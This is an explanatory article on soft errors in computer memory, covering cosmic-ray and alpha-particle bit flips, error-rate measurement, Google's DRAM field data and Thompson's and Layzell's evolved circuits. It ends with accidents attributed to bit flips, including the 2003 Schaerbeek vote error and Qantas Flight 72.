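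Neutrons had probably been flipping bits on the ground before May and Woods published. The first Cray-1 supercomputer, on trial at Los Alamos in 1976, recorded 152 memory errors in about 910 hours of use, or about one every six hours. Normand, Wert and colleagues calculated in *First Record of Single Event Upset on the Ground* (2010) how sensitive each bit would have to be to neutrons to explain this rate, given that Los Alamos receives about six times as many neutrons as New York. The result fell within the range that laboratories had measured for similar chips. This makes neutrons a plausible cause, although alpha particles could have contributed, and nobody ran the machine underground to check.

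Slow neutrons, which have too little energy to break apart silicon nuclei, can still cause errors if the chip contains boron. About a fifth of natural boron is the isotope boron-10, which captures a slow neutron and splits into a lithium nucleus and an alpha particle. Many chips once had a layer of boron-rich glass next to their transistors. In 2000, Baumann and Smith of Texas Instruments measured this effect in SRAM and projected that it would cause about five times as many errors in the field as fast neutrons did. Manufacturers could largely solve the problem by removing the glass or using boron with little boron-10.

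One particle can flip bits in several cells. O'Gorman and colleagues saw up to five errors from a single event, always in neighbouring columns of the chip, and cosmic rays caused such groups more than twice as often as alpha particles did. Some error-correcting codes can repair only one flip per word, so designers interleave words, placing bits of different words next to each other. A particle that flips three neighbouring cells then causes one correctable error in each of three words. The tester O'Gorman and colleagues used took two or three minutes to find each error, so separate strikes could in principle look simultaneous. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) describes a chip that largely removes this ambiguity by scanning for errors eight million times a second.

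### FIT rates and beam tests

Errors in any one chip are so rare that engineers count them in FIT, short for "failures in time". One FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. The expected number of errors is

FIT per device × number of devices × hours ÷ 10⁹.

The 24 errors in East Fishkill correspond to 5,950 FIT per chip. A personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory needed 16 of these chips, so over the 8,760 hours in a year it could expect

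5,950 × 16 × 8,760 ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 0.83 errors.

Its owner would probably blame the software. A company with 10,000 such computers could expect 8,300 errors a year, or about 23 a day.

DRAM has since become much less sensitive per bit, but computers contain far more of it. Rauch's chart of industry trends shows a soft error rate of about 1% per gigabyte per year for DRAM of the 2000s, or roughly 1,140 FIT per gigabyte. At that rate, a server with 512 gigabytes would have about five soft errors a year, and a fleet of 100,000 such servers would have about one a minute. These are rough estimates because the rate depends heavily on the chip. Ziegler's *Trends in Electronic Reliability* reports a more than thousandfold difference between 16-megabit DRAMs from different manufacturers, mainly because some designs stored the charge where it was exposed to the silicon beneath.

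Measuring such rates by waiting for natural errors is slow. Ziegler calculates that 500 chips with a rate of 5,000 FIT each would take about nine months to produce 16 failures, by which time the manufacturer is already selling the chip. Engineers therefore put chips in a beam of neutrons or protons from an accelerator. Suppose 10 billion neutrons per square centimetre pass through a memory of one million bits and flip 100 of them. Each bit then has a cross-section, or effective target area, of

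100 ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁰) = 10⁻¹⁴ cm².

In New York City, about 13 neutrons with energies above 10 MeV cross each square centimetre per hour. Multiplying this rate by the cross-section per bit and the number of bits gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ errors an hour, or 130 FIT. A full calculation repeats this multiplication for each energy and adds up the results, because fast neutrons are more likely to flip a bit than slow ones. At the natural rate, the number of neutrons used to measure the cross-section would take nearly 90,000 years to arrive.

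IBM's beam tests predicted failure rates within about 30% of those it measured on the ground. Around 2002, Ziegler was less confident in such predictions for newer chips. Half the neutron-induced failures in a 1988 SRAM came from neutrons above 900 MeV, but for a chip from 2000 that threshold had fallen to 80 MeV. Measurements of natural neutrons at these lower energies disagreed by up to a factor of 100, possibly because building materials affect them. The industry now uses a standard neutron spectrum for New York, which makes results comparable but doesn't show how many neutrons reach a server in a particular building.

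### Errors in Google's servers

Field data told a different story from laboratory tests. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, studied most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008, covering many millions of days of operation by individual memory modules. Each year, about a third of the machines and more than 8% of the modules had at least one error that the hardware corrected. The average was nearly 4,000 errors per module per year, which is far higher than radiation alone would explain:

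| Memory | Errors included | FIT per megabit |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 2107, late 1970s | Soft errors | 2,500,000–7,500,000 |
| IBM's test of 4-megabit DRAM, 1992 | Soft errors | About 1,500 |
| Earlier studies cited by Schroeder and colleagues | Mostly soft errors in laboratory tests | 200–5,000 |
| Google's servers, 2006–2008 | All corrected errors | 25,000–75,000 |

About nine in ten modules had no errors in a given year, and a fifth of the affected modules accounted for more than 94% of the errors. If particles striking at random had caused these errors, nearly every module would have had thousands. A module with one error was also 13 to 228 times as likely as other modules to have another in the same month. This suggests defective cells, which keep failing, because one particle strike does not make another more likely.

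Google's way of counting errors magnified the difference. Some of its servers scrubbed one gigabyte of memory every 45 minutes. In a one-gigabyte module, a cell permanently stuck at the wrong value could therefore register an error 32 times a day, or nearly 12,000 times a year, while a particle strike would register only once because the scrubber would then correct the bit. Machines that used their memory more also had more errors, as one would expect if programs kept accessing defective cells. Temperature had little effect once Schroeder and colleagues controlled for usage.

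They could not reliably tell permanent faults from soft errors in individual cases, so they relied on these patterns to conclude that permanent faults dominated. In *Cosmic Rays Don't Strike Twice*, Hwang, Stefanovici and Schroeder (2012) examined the question with more detailed records, covering nearly 300 terabyte-years of memory in two IBM Blue Gene supercomputers, a Canadian research cluster and 20,000 Google servers. They too attributed a large fraction of the errors to permanent faults. According to StorageMojo's *DRAM errors soft and hard* (2012), some cells fell between the two categories because they had become error-prone without being permanently stuck.

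These results undermine a fault model in which all memory errors are independent, though they don't refute the laboratory measurements of soft errors. A single-error-correcting code can correct only one wrong bit per word, so if one bit is permanently wrong, a further flip in the same word makes the error uncorrectable. At Google, a memory module was 27 to more than 400 times as likely to have an uncorrectable error in a month when it also had corrected errors. Even in those months, the chance was at most 2.3%, too low for most companies to justify replacing every module with corrected errors.

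### Newer transistors and memory

Smaller transistors have a lower critical charge, which makes them easier to upset, but they also collect less charge from a passing particle. The second effect has often been larger. Ziegler found that the cosmic-ray error rate of DRAM fell about a millionfold per bit over 15 years. For fast SRAM, the rate per bit fell only about tenfold while the number of bits per chip rose a thousandfold, so the rate per chip rose about a hundredfold.

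FinFET transistors later made upsets much less frequent, because their current flows through a thin upright fin with little silicon around it to collect charge. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026) puts the reduction at roughly tenfold for the 16-nanometre generation. It adds that DRAM, including the stacked high-bandwidth memory beside many AI processors, remains more sensitive than logic. Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER* that errors per bit rose between the 7- and 5-nanometre generations, then fell between 5 and 3. The 3-nanometre rate also depended exponentially on supply voltage, so designers who lower the voltage to save power may lose some of that improvement.

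Chipmakers are now moving to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon. *Prediction of Alpha-Particle-Immune Gate-All-Around Field-Effect Transistors* (Lu, Arghavani and Wong, 2025) describes a memory cell, designed using simulations, that no single alpha particle could flip. Fragments from a neutron collision can deposit more charge than an alpha particle, so such a cell might still be vulnerable to cosmic rays.

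Upsets that affect several cells make up a growing share of SRAM upsets as cells shrink, according to data in *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025). *Characterization of Single Bit and Multiple Cell Soft Error Events* finds that they have become less frequent, especially with FinFETs. Both can be true if single-cell upsets have fallen even faster. Chip designers need to know the total upset rate, which determines how often correction is necessary, and the number of cells each upset affects, which determines how far apart to place the bits of a word (interleaving). In *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes* (2024), Gupta, Lo and Callegari of Nvidia describe using neutron-beam results to decide how much error-correcting logic a chip needs and to check its interleaving.

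As critical charge falls, other particles may also become important. Muons account for about 70% of the secondary cosmic-ray particles at the ground, but most pass through a chip too fast to deposit much charge. Hashimoto (2022) calculates that a muon at 1,000 MeV leaves only 0.02 fC in half a micrometre of silicon, while one that has slowed to 0.04 MeV leaves 1.8 fC, which can be enough to flip a bit in a modern device. Very small transistors can also suffer lasting damage. Xiong (2025), in *Assessment of Single-Particle Displacement Damage in 14-nm and 5-nm FinFET SRAMs*, reports that single particles displaced atoms in 14-nanometre memory cells and left defects in the crystal. Such a defect can be comparable in size to the transistor and may severely degrade it, so the same kind of strike that causes a soft error could also cause a permanent fault.

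## Evolved circuits that used unintended physics, from 1996

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson and colleagues at the University of Sussex produced circuits that nobody had designed to behave digitally. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that scores a population of candidate designs and breeds the next generation from the better ones, with random changes. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argued that rules such as synchronising everything to one clock exist to make circuits simple enough for people to analyse, so an automatic search can do without them. They also doubted that simulations could score the candidates, because modelling semiconductor physics in detail might take as long as testing real circuits, or might not be feasible. The group therefore tested its candidates on physical hardware. An early result was a controller with 32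 bits of memory that steered a robot away from walls.

### Telling two tones apart

In 1996, Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* reported the first use of this method on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic depends on configuration bits that software can rewrite. The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has a 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell can compute any Boolean function of two inputs and pass signals between its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, and the resulting 1,800-bit string was the circuit's genotype. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any string.

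The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, at 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by outputting a steady 5 V for one and 0 V for the other. Thompson provided no clock or external timing components, which would have made the task easy. A cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Davidson's *Creatures from Primordial Silicon* describes a circuit that responds to the spoken words "go" and "stop", but the published experiment used only the two tones.

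The algorithm started with 50 random strings. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and filled the other 49 places with offspring of the previous generation. Fitter strings had more offspring. Two parents exchanged sections of their strings 70% of the time, and each offspring had an average of 2.7 mutations. Testing a circuit took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The run tested about a quarter of a million circuits, out of 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings.

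In each test, the circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, and the circuit's fitness was proportional to

|k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|.

The constants k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal, so the score measures the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Since the formula takes the absolute value, either tone could produce the high output.

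Thompson needed two constants because of a flaw in the measurement. If a circuit just copies its input, its output averages about 2.5 V for both tones, so it should score zero. But the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies, and Thompson's constants imply a difference of about 0.7%. With equal constants, copying the input got a small positive score, and the population became stuck on this useless solution. Thompson fixed the problem by choosing constants that made copying score exactly zero.

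An earlier scoring method had also failed. It registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1. If a mutation moves the circuit slightly closer to a solution by raising the average output for one tone by a tenth of a volt, the integrator's score improves, but a threshold score changes only if the voltage crosses the threshold. The successful score therefore depended on voltages that the digital description leaves out.

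An oscilloscope on the output pin showed how the best circuit changed:

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, irregular | Mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
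| 3,500 | Low, apart from rare spikes | High, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* reports that the success rate passed 50% at generation 1,400, but guessing between two tones would also be right half the time. Thompson's paper gives only the waveforms and fitness scores, not a success rate.

Even at generation 220, the output contained an oscillation too fast for the chip's gates to produce by switching between 0 and 1. The voltage stayed slightly below the normal level for a 1. Each gate is a high-gain amplifier that behaves digitally only if designers follow rules such as clocking. Thompson's algorithm did not enforce such rules, so it was searching among analogue circuits, although the parts were sold as digital.

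### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the final circuit needed. He first traced every connected path to the output, which eliminated about half of the cells and wires. A program then picked cells at random and clamped each one, fixing its output at a constant 0 or 1. If performance fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place. Some cells in one corner had effects too small for the automatic test to detect, although clamping them all together caused noticeable errors. For these, Thompson watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

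The circuit distinguished the tones with only 32 cells. The search also showed that a few cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, mattered even though no connected path led from them to the output. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit. Two signals passed through that cell, but none of its neighbours used the output that Thompson had clamped.

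Thompson suggested that the grey cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Agarwal's two inverters had similarly interfered through a shared supply wire, but in the FPGA the interference helped the circuit work.

### How the circuit measured time

Thompson and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, later put considerable effort into explaining the circuit. They found that whenever the input went high, a cascade of gates forced every feedback loop into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, and nothing switched again until the input fell. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, the output was correct for the length of the pulse that had just ended, which was 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. The circuit had retained information about the pulse's length while none of its gates were switching.

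Thompson and Layzell checked in several ways that the circuit was inactive during the pulse. The chip's power consumption dropped to its idle level. They routed internal signals to an output pin one at a time and saw no activity, and a detector they built for very short pulses found none either. They also ruled out heating as the explanation. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance in the chip slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. This would change the starting state of an oscillation that began when the input fell, and the rest of the circuit would convert the difference into a steady output. They could explain and simulate this last step but could not identify the capacitance. A simulation of the whole circuit could not tell the tones apart, even with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances. A copy built from separate chips also failed.

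The circuit's ancestry is even stronger evidence that logic alone could not explain its behaviour. Thompson and Layzell found the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all, and its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The mutations between them had changed details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell ignored. The digital model therefore predicts the same behaviour for both circuits, and it was wrong about at least one of them.

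The later analysis found that the grey cells fine-tuned signal timing. All of them lay on or beside the routes of signals whose timing was critical, and changing those signals' delays in a simulation caused errors similar to those from clamping the cells. The analysis also showed that every high half-cycle reset the whole circuit to a known state, so the circuit was unlikely to fail suddenly after a long period of correct operation. Short fitness tests cannot detect that risk.

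### Other temperatures and other chips

During evolution, the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C. At that temperature, the final circuit output a steady 0 V for every frequency Thompson tried below 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 V for every one above 4.5 kHz, so it had a wide margin around both test tones. Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. The hot chip's output for the fast tone dropped to 0 V for a small fraction of the time, and the cold chip's output for the slow tone jumped to 5 V for a small fraction of the time.

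The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range it was exposed to during evolution and deteriorated gradually outside it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, overstates this sensitivity when it says the circuit worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab".

In the 1996 paper, Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The score of the previously best circuit fell by about 7% there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the population had fully adapted. The paper did not test other chips. Thompson and Layzell later found that the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model. They did not report a complete failure, though popular accounts often say the circuit failed on any other chip.

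Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten FPGAs from different production batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would score badly on the others. According to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021), Thompson later built an apparatus for exposing circuits to controlled conditions, which he called the Evolvatron. In *Explorations in design space* (1999), Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum set out a strategy for evolving robust circuits and judged that useful unconventional ones were "in sight". Sussex researchers later evolved circuits that worked in several areas of a programmable transistor array, which shows that evolution can produce some portability if circuits are tested for it.

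### The evolved radio

FPGAs gave researchers little control over components and little access for test equipment. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) therefore introduced a board on which a computer could connect plug-in components in any combination, through a triangular grid of electronic switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) described what happened when Layzell used the board to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate a regular signal.

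The components were ten transistors, and the target was a frequency of 25 kHz. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but Layzell supplied none. In preliminary runs he had rewarded only oscillation, and evolution never got started because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was only noise. With a for the output's amplitude and f for its average frequency, the fitness was

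a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and simply a otherwise. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewarded a constant pitch. The 60 Hz limit prevented the equipment from mistaking mains hum, which is 50 Hz in Britain, for oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, with frequencies within 1% of the target. These oscillators also depended on their particular hardware. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%, and simulated versions did not oscillate even when Layzell included all the stray capacitance he expected.

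The famous "radio" circuits were not among these successes. They had high fitness, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, which were steady enough over the 2-millisecond test to score well. The fitness function excluded mains hum, the only stray signal Layzell had anticipated, but not radio waves.

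A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. Bird and Layzell identified the circuit board's metal tracks as the aerial. The tracks were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Many of the non-oscillating circuits also responded to people. When somebody's hand came close, the output voltage rose and stayed high, and it fell if that person touched an earthed object. This confirmed that the inputs were sensitive enough to act as a radio. It is less certain that the PCs were the source of the signal, since the paper describes no test such as switching them off.

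Other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because it provided a path to ground. Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. One of these restarted with the iron on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed an electric charge left by that sequence.

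Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) contrasts such results with designs that "play within the rules". The algorithm's only rules were the physical limits of the board and the fitness function, which rewarded a strong signal from any source. The radio circuits followed these rules but did not do what Layzell wanted.

### Pask's ear and the case against simulation

Bird and Layzell considered the radio only the second device ever to construct a new sensor in a way comparable to biological evolution, for example when jaw bones gradually became part of the mammalian ear. The first was an electrochemical device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

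Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. Because a thread conducts better than the solution, it carried more current, while unused threads dissolved. Pask rewarded useful behaviour by increasing the current, so the threads could grow further. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetism and chemistry. In about half a day, Pask trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He grew others that could detect magnetism or differences in acidity.

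The radio and the ear had three properties that Bird and Layzell considered necessary for making new sensors. Both existed in the physical world, and their parts had no fixed roles and responded to many kinds of stimulus. Bird and Layzell argued that simulation cannot produce new sensors in practice. A programmer has to decide in advance which stimuli exist and how each affects the device. Evolution can only choose from that list, and nobody simulating the oscillator would have included the PCs in the room.

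Their own experiments show both the strength and the limits of this argument. They reproduced the circuits' dependence on the oscilloscope in simulation by adding one resistor, so a simulation can include an unexpected interaction once somebody has found it. In principle, a complete physical model of the room would also contain the radio waves, but it would take far too much computation. The argument is therefore about discovery, because a physical test includes every influence present in the room without extra effort, whether or not the experimenter knows about it.

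### Replications on modern chips

Research on evolving FPGA circuits at this level nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, whose public configuration format let researchers change individual connections. Manufacturers of later FPGAs kept their formats secret and often encrypted them. In 2015, programmers demonstrated a reverse-engineered description of the format for a cheap chip, the Lattice iCE40, which made such experiments possible again.

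Whitley and colleagues first checked how much supposedly identical iCE40 chips differ. They loaded the same hand-designed oscillator into four of them and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They then evolved a low-frequency oscillator, scoring each candidate by the number of pulses it produced in one second. The best circuit reached the target count, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, which the score didn't check, and the rate drifted by up to 100 Hz.

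This circuit transferred poorly. On two other iCE40 chips it produced no output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz, very different from its frequency on the original chip. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip warmed up. It recovered its usual behaviour in both cases, but it was far more fragile than Thompson's tone discriminator.

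Whitley and colleagues had not yet recreated the tone discriminator itself. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) did so in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* by mapping the old Xilinx cells onto an iCE40. Their system could reconfigure the chip at more than 130 times the rate of previous approaches. Each upload took Whitley and colleagues about 3.5 seconds, a delay they compared to the one in Thompson's experiments. But Thompson reported that configuring the chip took negligible time, and that the five-second test of each circuit accounted for nearly all of the two to three weeks his experiment took.

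### Why engineers kept designing circuits by other means

Whitley and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the loss of the Xilinx chip and see no evidence that the method had reached a dead end. That loss explains why work on FPGAs stopped, but not why industry never adopted the method. Layzell's motherboard did not need a Xilinx chip, and its circuits still changed frequency when he replaced a transistor.

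A manufacturer needs one design that works on millions of chips, and Whitley and colleagues acknowledge that this is why most evolutionary design uses simulation. Simulated components are all identical, or vary in ways the engineer has specified. Evolution on physical hardware can meet the same requirement only by testing many chips under many conditions, which makes the experiments more expensive and rules out some of the effects that made the circuits so compact. Bird and Layzell described a similar trade-off, in which constraints make an evolved circuit easier to understand but exclude the unconventional designs that were the reason for using evolution.

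Engineers must also be able to verify what they sell. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* points out that a circuit no human fully understands is hard, perhaps impossible, to verify completely. Thompson and Layzell's analysis of a 32-cell circuit gave some assurance about its long-term behaviour, but it took far more skilled work than evolving the circuit did.

Dependence on one chip is less of a problem if the manufacturer adjusts every chip separately. Whitley and colleagues cite work from 2006 in which a genetic algorithm tuned the clock timing of finished chips to compensate for small manufacturing differences. The engineers wanted each solution to fit a single chip, and the rest of the design remained conventional.

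Recent evolutionary methods mostly work at higher layers. *SPECS* (2026) evolves analogue circuits, choosing both components and connections, but restricts the wiring so that every candidate is valid. According to the paper, analogue design still depends heavily on experts because evolutionary methods have been hard to scale. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) uses AI agents to evolve the software that places a design on an FPGA and routes its connections, rather than the circuit itself. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) cites Thompson's work but replaces evolution with a trained neural network that adjusts a circuit's gates. The system recovered from more than 99.99% of soft-error patterns, including some five times larger than those in its training. The gates settle into ordinary Boolean logic, so engineers can still formally verify the circuits.

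## Accidents and malfunctions attributed to bit flips, 2003 to 2026

Thompson and Layzell could study their circuit for years because it behaved the same way every time they ran it. Most soft errors, by contrast, happen only once, and the program or a restart soon overwrites the wrong value, so investigators who suspect that a bit flip caused an accident can rarely examine the flipped bit. They have to rule out other causes, such as software bugs and broken parts, and look for details of the failure that a bit flip would explain better than those causes would.

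### 4,096 extra votes in Schaerbeek

On the night of Belgium's federal election, 18 May 2003, officials in the Brussels municipality of Schaerbeek found that one candidate had more personal votes than the candidate's party list had in total. This was impossible because nobody could vote for a candidate without also voting for the list. Voters recorded their choices on magnetic cards, which they put into an electronic urn run by a PC. The officials traced the error to one polling station, and when they ran its cards through again, the candidate's total fell by exactly 4,096.

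Computers store vote counts in binary, where the thirteenth bit from the right is worth 2¹², or 4,096. Flipping that bit from 0 to 1 adds 4,096 votes. Paul (2003), an outside programmer who audited the voting software, found that it allowed at most 2,000 votes per polling station, so the thirteenth bit should always have been 0 and real votes could not account for the surplus.

If the counter had 16 bits, it could be wrong by any amount from 1 to 65,535, and only 16 of those amounts are powers of two. If all the amounts were equally likely, the chance of a power of two would be about one in 4,096. But a software bug is more likely than that to produce one, because programmers often use powers of two for memory sizes and single-bit operations. The power of two is therefore strong evidence for a flip, but weaker than this calculation implies.

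The official account is the Belgian College of Experts' *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003). The experts tested the PC's memory, repeated the closing of the polling station and simulated a vote for the candidate, but could not reproduce the 4,096-vote error. The program kept votes in a buffer until the polls closed, then added them to counters set to zero that morning. The experts reviewed the source code, found no instruction that could have added the extra votes, and concluded that the cause was "very probably" a spontaneous, random bit inversion.

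The experts did not say what had flipped the bit. Next Nature (2017) reported 14 years later that the engineer Bharat Bhuva considered solar radiation the most likely cause. The experts' evidence supports a bit flip but does not show whether the cause was a particle from space, an alpha particle from the chip's packaging, or a marginal memory cell.

The experts also reported no anomalies in the voting programs, but Paul found several, including a password routine that copied the wrong length of data and a misused random-number function that put a timestamp on each voter's card. Paul did not connect any of these bugs to the extra votes, though they show that the official code review could miss mistakes.

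Officials noticed the error only because it was so large. A flip in the third bit would have added four votes, which could easily have gone unnoticed. According to the Belgian College of Experts, the supplier duplicated every counter for the 2004 elections and made the urn compare the two copies when the polls closed. If the copies differed, the urn would not produce a results disk.

### Qantas Flight 72

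On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which supply measurements such as speed and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two minutes before the dive, one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, probably because it labeled one measurement as another. The flight computers compared the angle of attack from all three units but relied mainly on two. If either of those two disagreed with the other units, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for single spikes, but the computers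 could accept a false value if two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB confirmed this design flaw, and Airbus corrected it.

The ATSB could not establish why the unit had failed. The unit worked normally once its power had been turned off and on again, and extensive testing did not bring the fault back. The investigators assessed each possible trigger:

| Possible trigger | Main evidence | ATSB's assessment |
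|---|---|---|
| Software bug | Two of the three known failures occurred in one unit, out of about 8,000 with similar software | Very unlikely |
| Corrupted software | The stored program was intact | Very unlikely |
| Hardware fault | Inspections and tests found none | Very unlikely |
| Heat, vibration or similar | Tests beyond the required standards caused no failure | Very unlikely |
| Interference from the aircraft's own systems | Tests found no problem but could not recreate the exact flight conditions | Unlikely |
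| Interference from other sources | A nearby naval transmitter induced only 1/25,000 of the current that the unit had to withstand | Very unlikely |
| Particle strike | The unit's memory had no error correction, but nobody had tested the affected units with particles | Insufficient evidence to estimate likelihood |

While the inquiry was still under way, FlightGlobal reported that the lack of other evidence had led the ATSB to consider a particle strike. Every other explanation was unlikely, but the final report did not conclude from this that a particle strike was the cause. In 2005, the unit's manufacturer had bombarded two versions of it with neutrons, which caused shutdowns and corrupted software but no data spikes. The older processor module, the type involved in the Qantas failures, was tested only once, and the neutrons' energy was too low to represent the full range found at altitude.

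An expert told the ATSB that the best test would be to expose the affected units to a neutron beam with a broad range of energies. The test was never done because Airbus and the unit's manufacturer did not think it worthwhile. They argued that earlier tests had shown some sensitivity to particles, that newer units had error correction, and that frequent shutdowns during the test might hide a rarer failure.

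The repeat failure in one unit is also evidence against random particle strikes alone. If three failures occur at random among 8,000 equally used units, the chance that at least two occur in the same unit is about one in 2,700. The ATSB concluded that the affected units probably had a hardware weakness, which some rare event then triggered. Their processor modules came from adjacent production batches of 50. If only those 100 modules had the weakness, the chance of a repeat rises to about 3%. A particle strike could still have triggered the failures in units with the weakness.

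### Toyota and the Bookout trial

From 2009, Toyota recalled millions of cars after complaints of unintended acceleration. In 2010, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked NASA to investigate whether the electronic throttle could be the cause. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, completed in January 2011, included single-event upsets among the possible failures. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NASA found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. The only causes the two agencies identified were sticking accelerator pedals and pedals trapped by objects such as floor mats.

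A critique prepared for the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) objected that NASA had concentrated on one scenario, in which the throttle opened wide, the brakes seemed ineffective and the car's computer recorded no fault code. Drivers had reported other kinds of unintended acceleration. NASA's conclusion was also about likely causes, so it did not rule out a rare one.

In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a 2007 crash in which a Toyota Camry failed to stop, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had examined Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single bit flip could stop the task that controlled the throttle while the rest of the program kept running. Barr's team had stopped this task in real cars and found that the driver could lose control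 of the engine speed. He also testified that the 2005 Camry's main memory lacked error correction, which NASA had believed it had.

Slides by Koopman (2014), another expert witness for the plaintiffs, show that Toyota's throttle controller had a second chip to monitor the main processor. Barr testified that the safeguards did not reliably detect the loss of the task. According to Koopman's slides, a driver might be unable to stop the car because pumping the brakes can use up their power assistance, and holding the car against a wide-open throttle then takes about 175 pounds of force on the pedal.

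Toyota blamed driver error, but the jury found the company liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Nobody showed that a bit had flipped in Bookout's car, and the verdict did not depend on one. Barr had also described ways in which the software could corrupt the same memory without a bit flip, for instance if its temporary data outgrew the space reserved for it. Barr's demonstration that electronics could cause the reported accelerations is compatible with NASA finding no evidence that they did, because a restart would erase the evidence of a stopped task.

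### JetBlue Flight 1230 and the A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, pitched down while cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to the preliminary report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Some press accounts described a plunge of thousands of feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

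The suspected cause was one of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the elevators, which control pitch, and the ailerons, which control roll. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, and ELAC 1 can take over if ELAC 2 fails. JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause and noted that the autopilot stayed on. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French air accident bureau (BEA), adds that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control switched between the ELACs.

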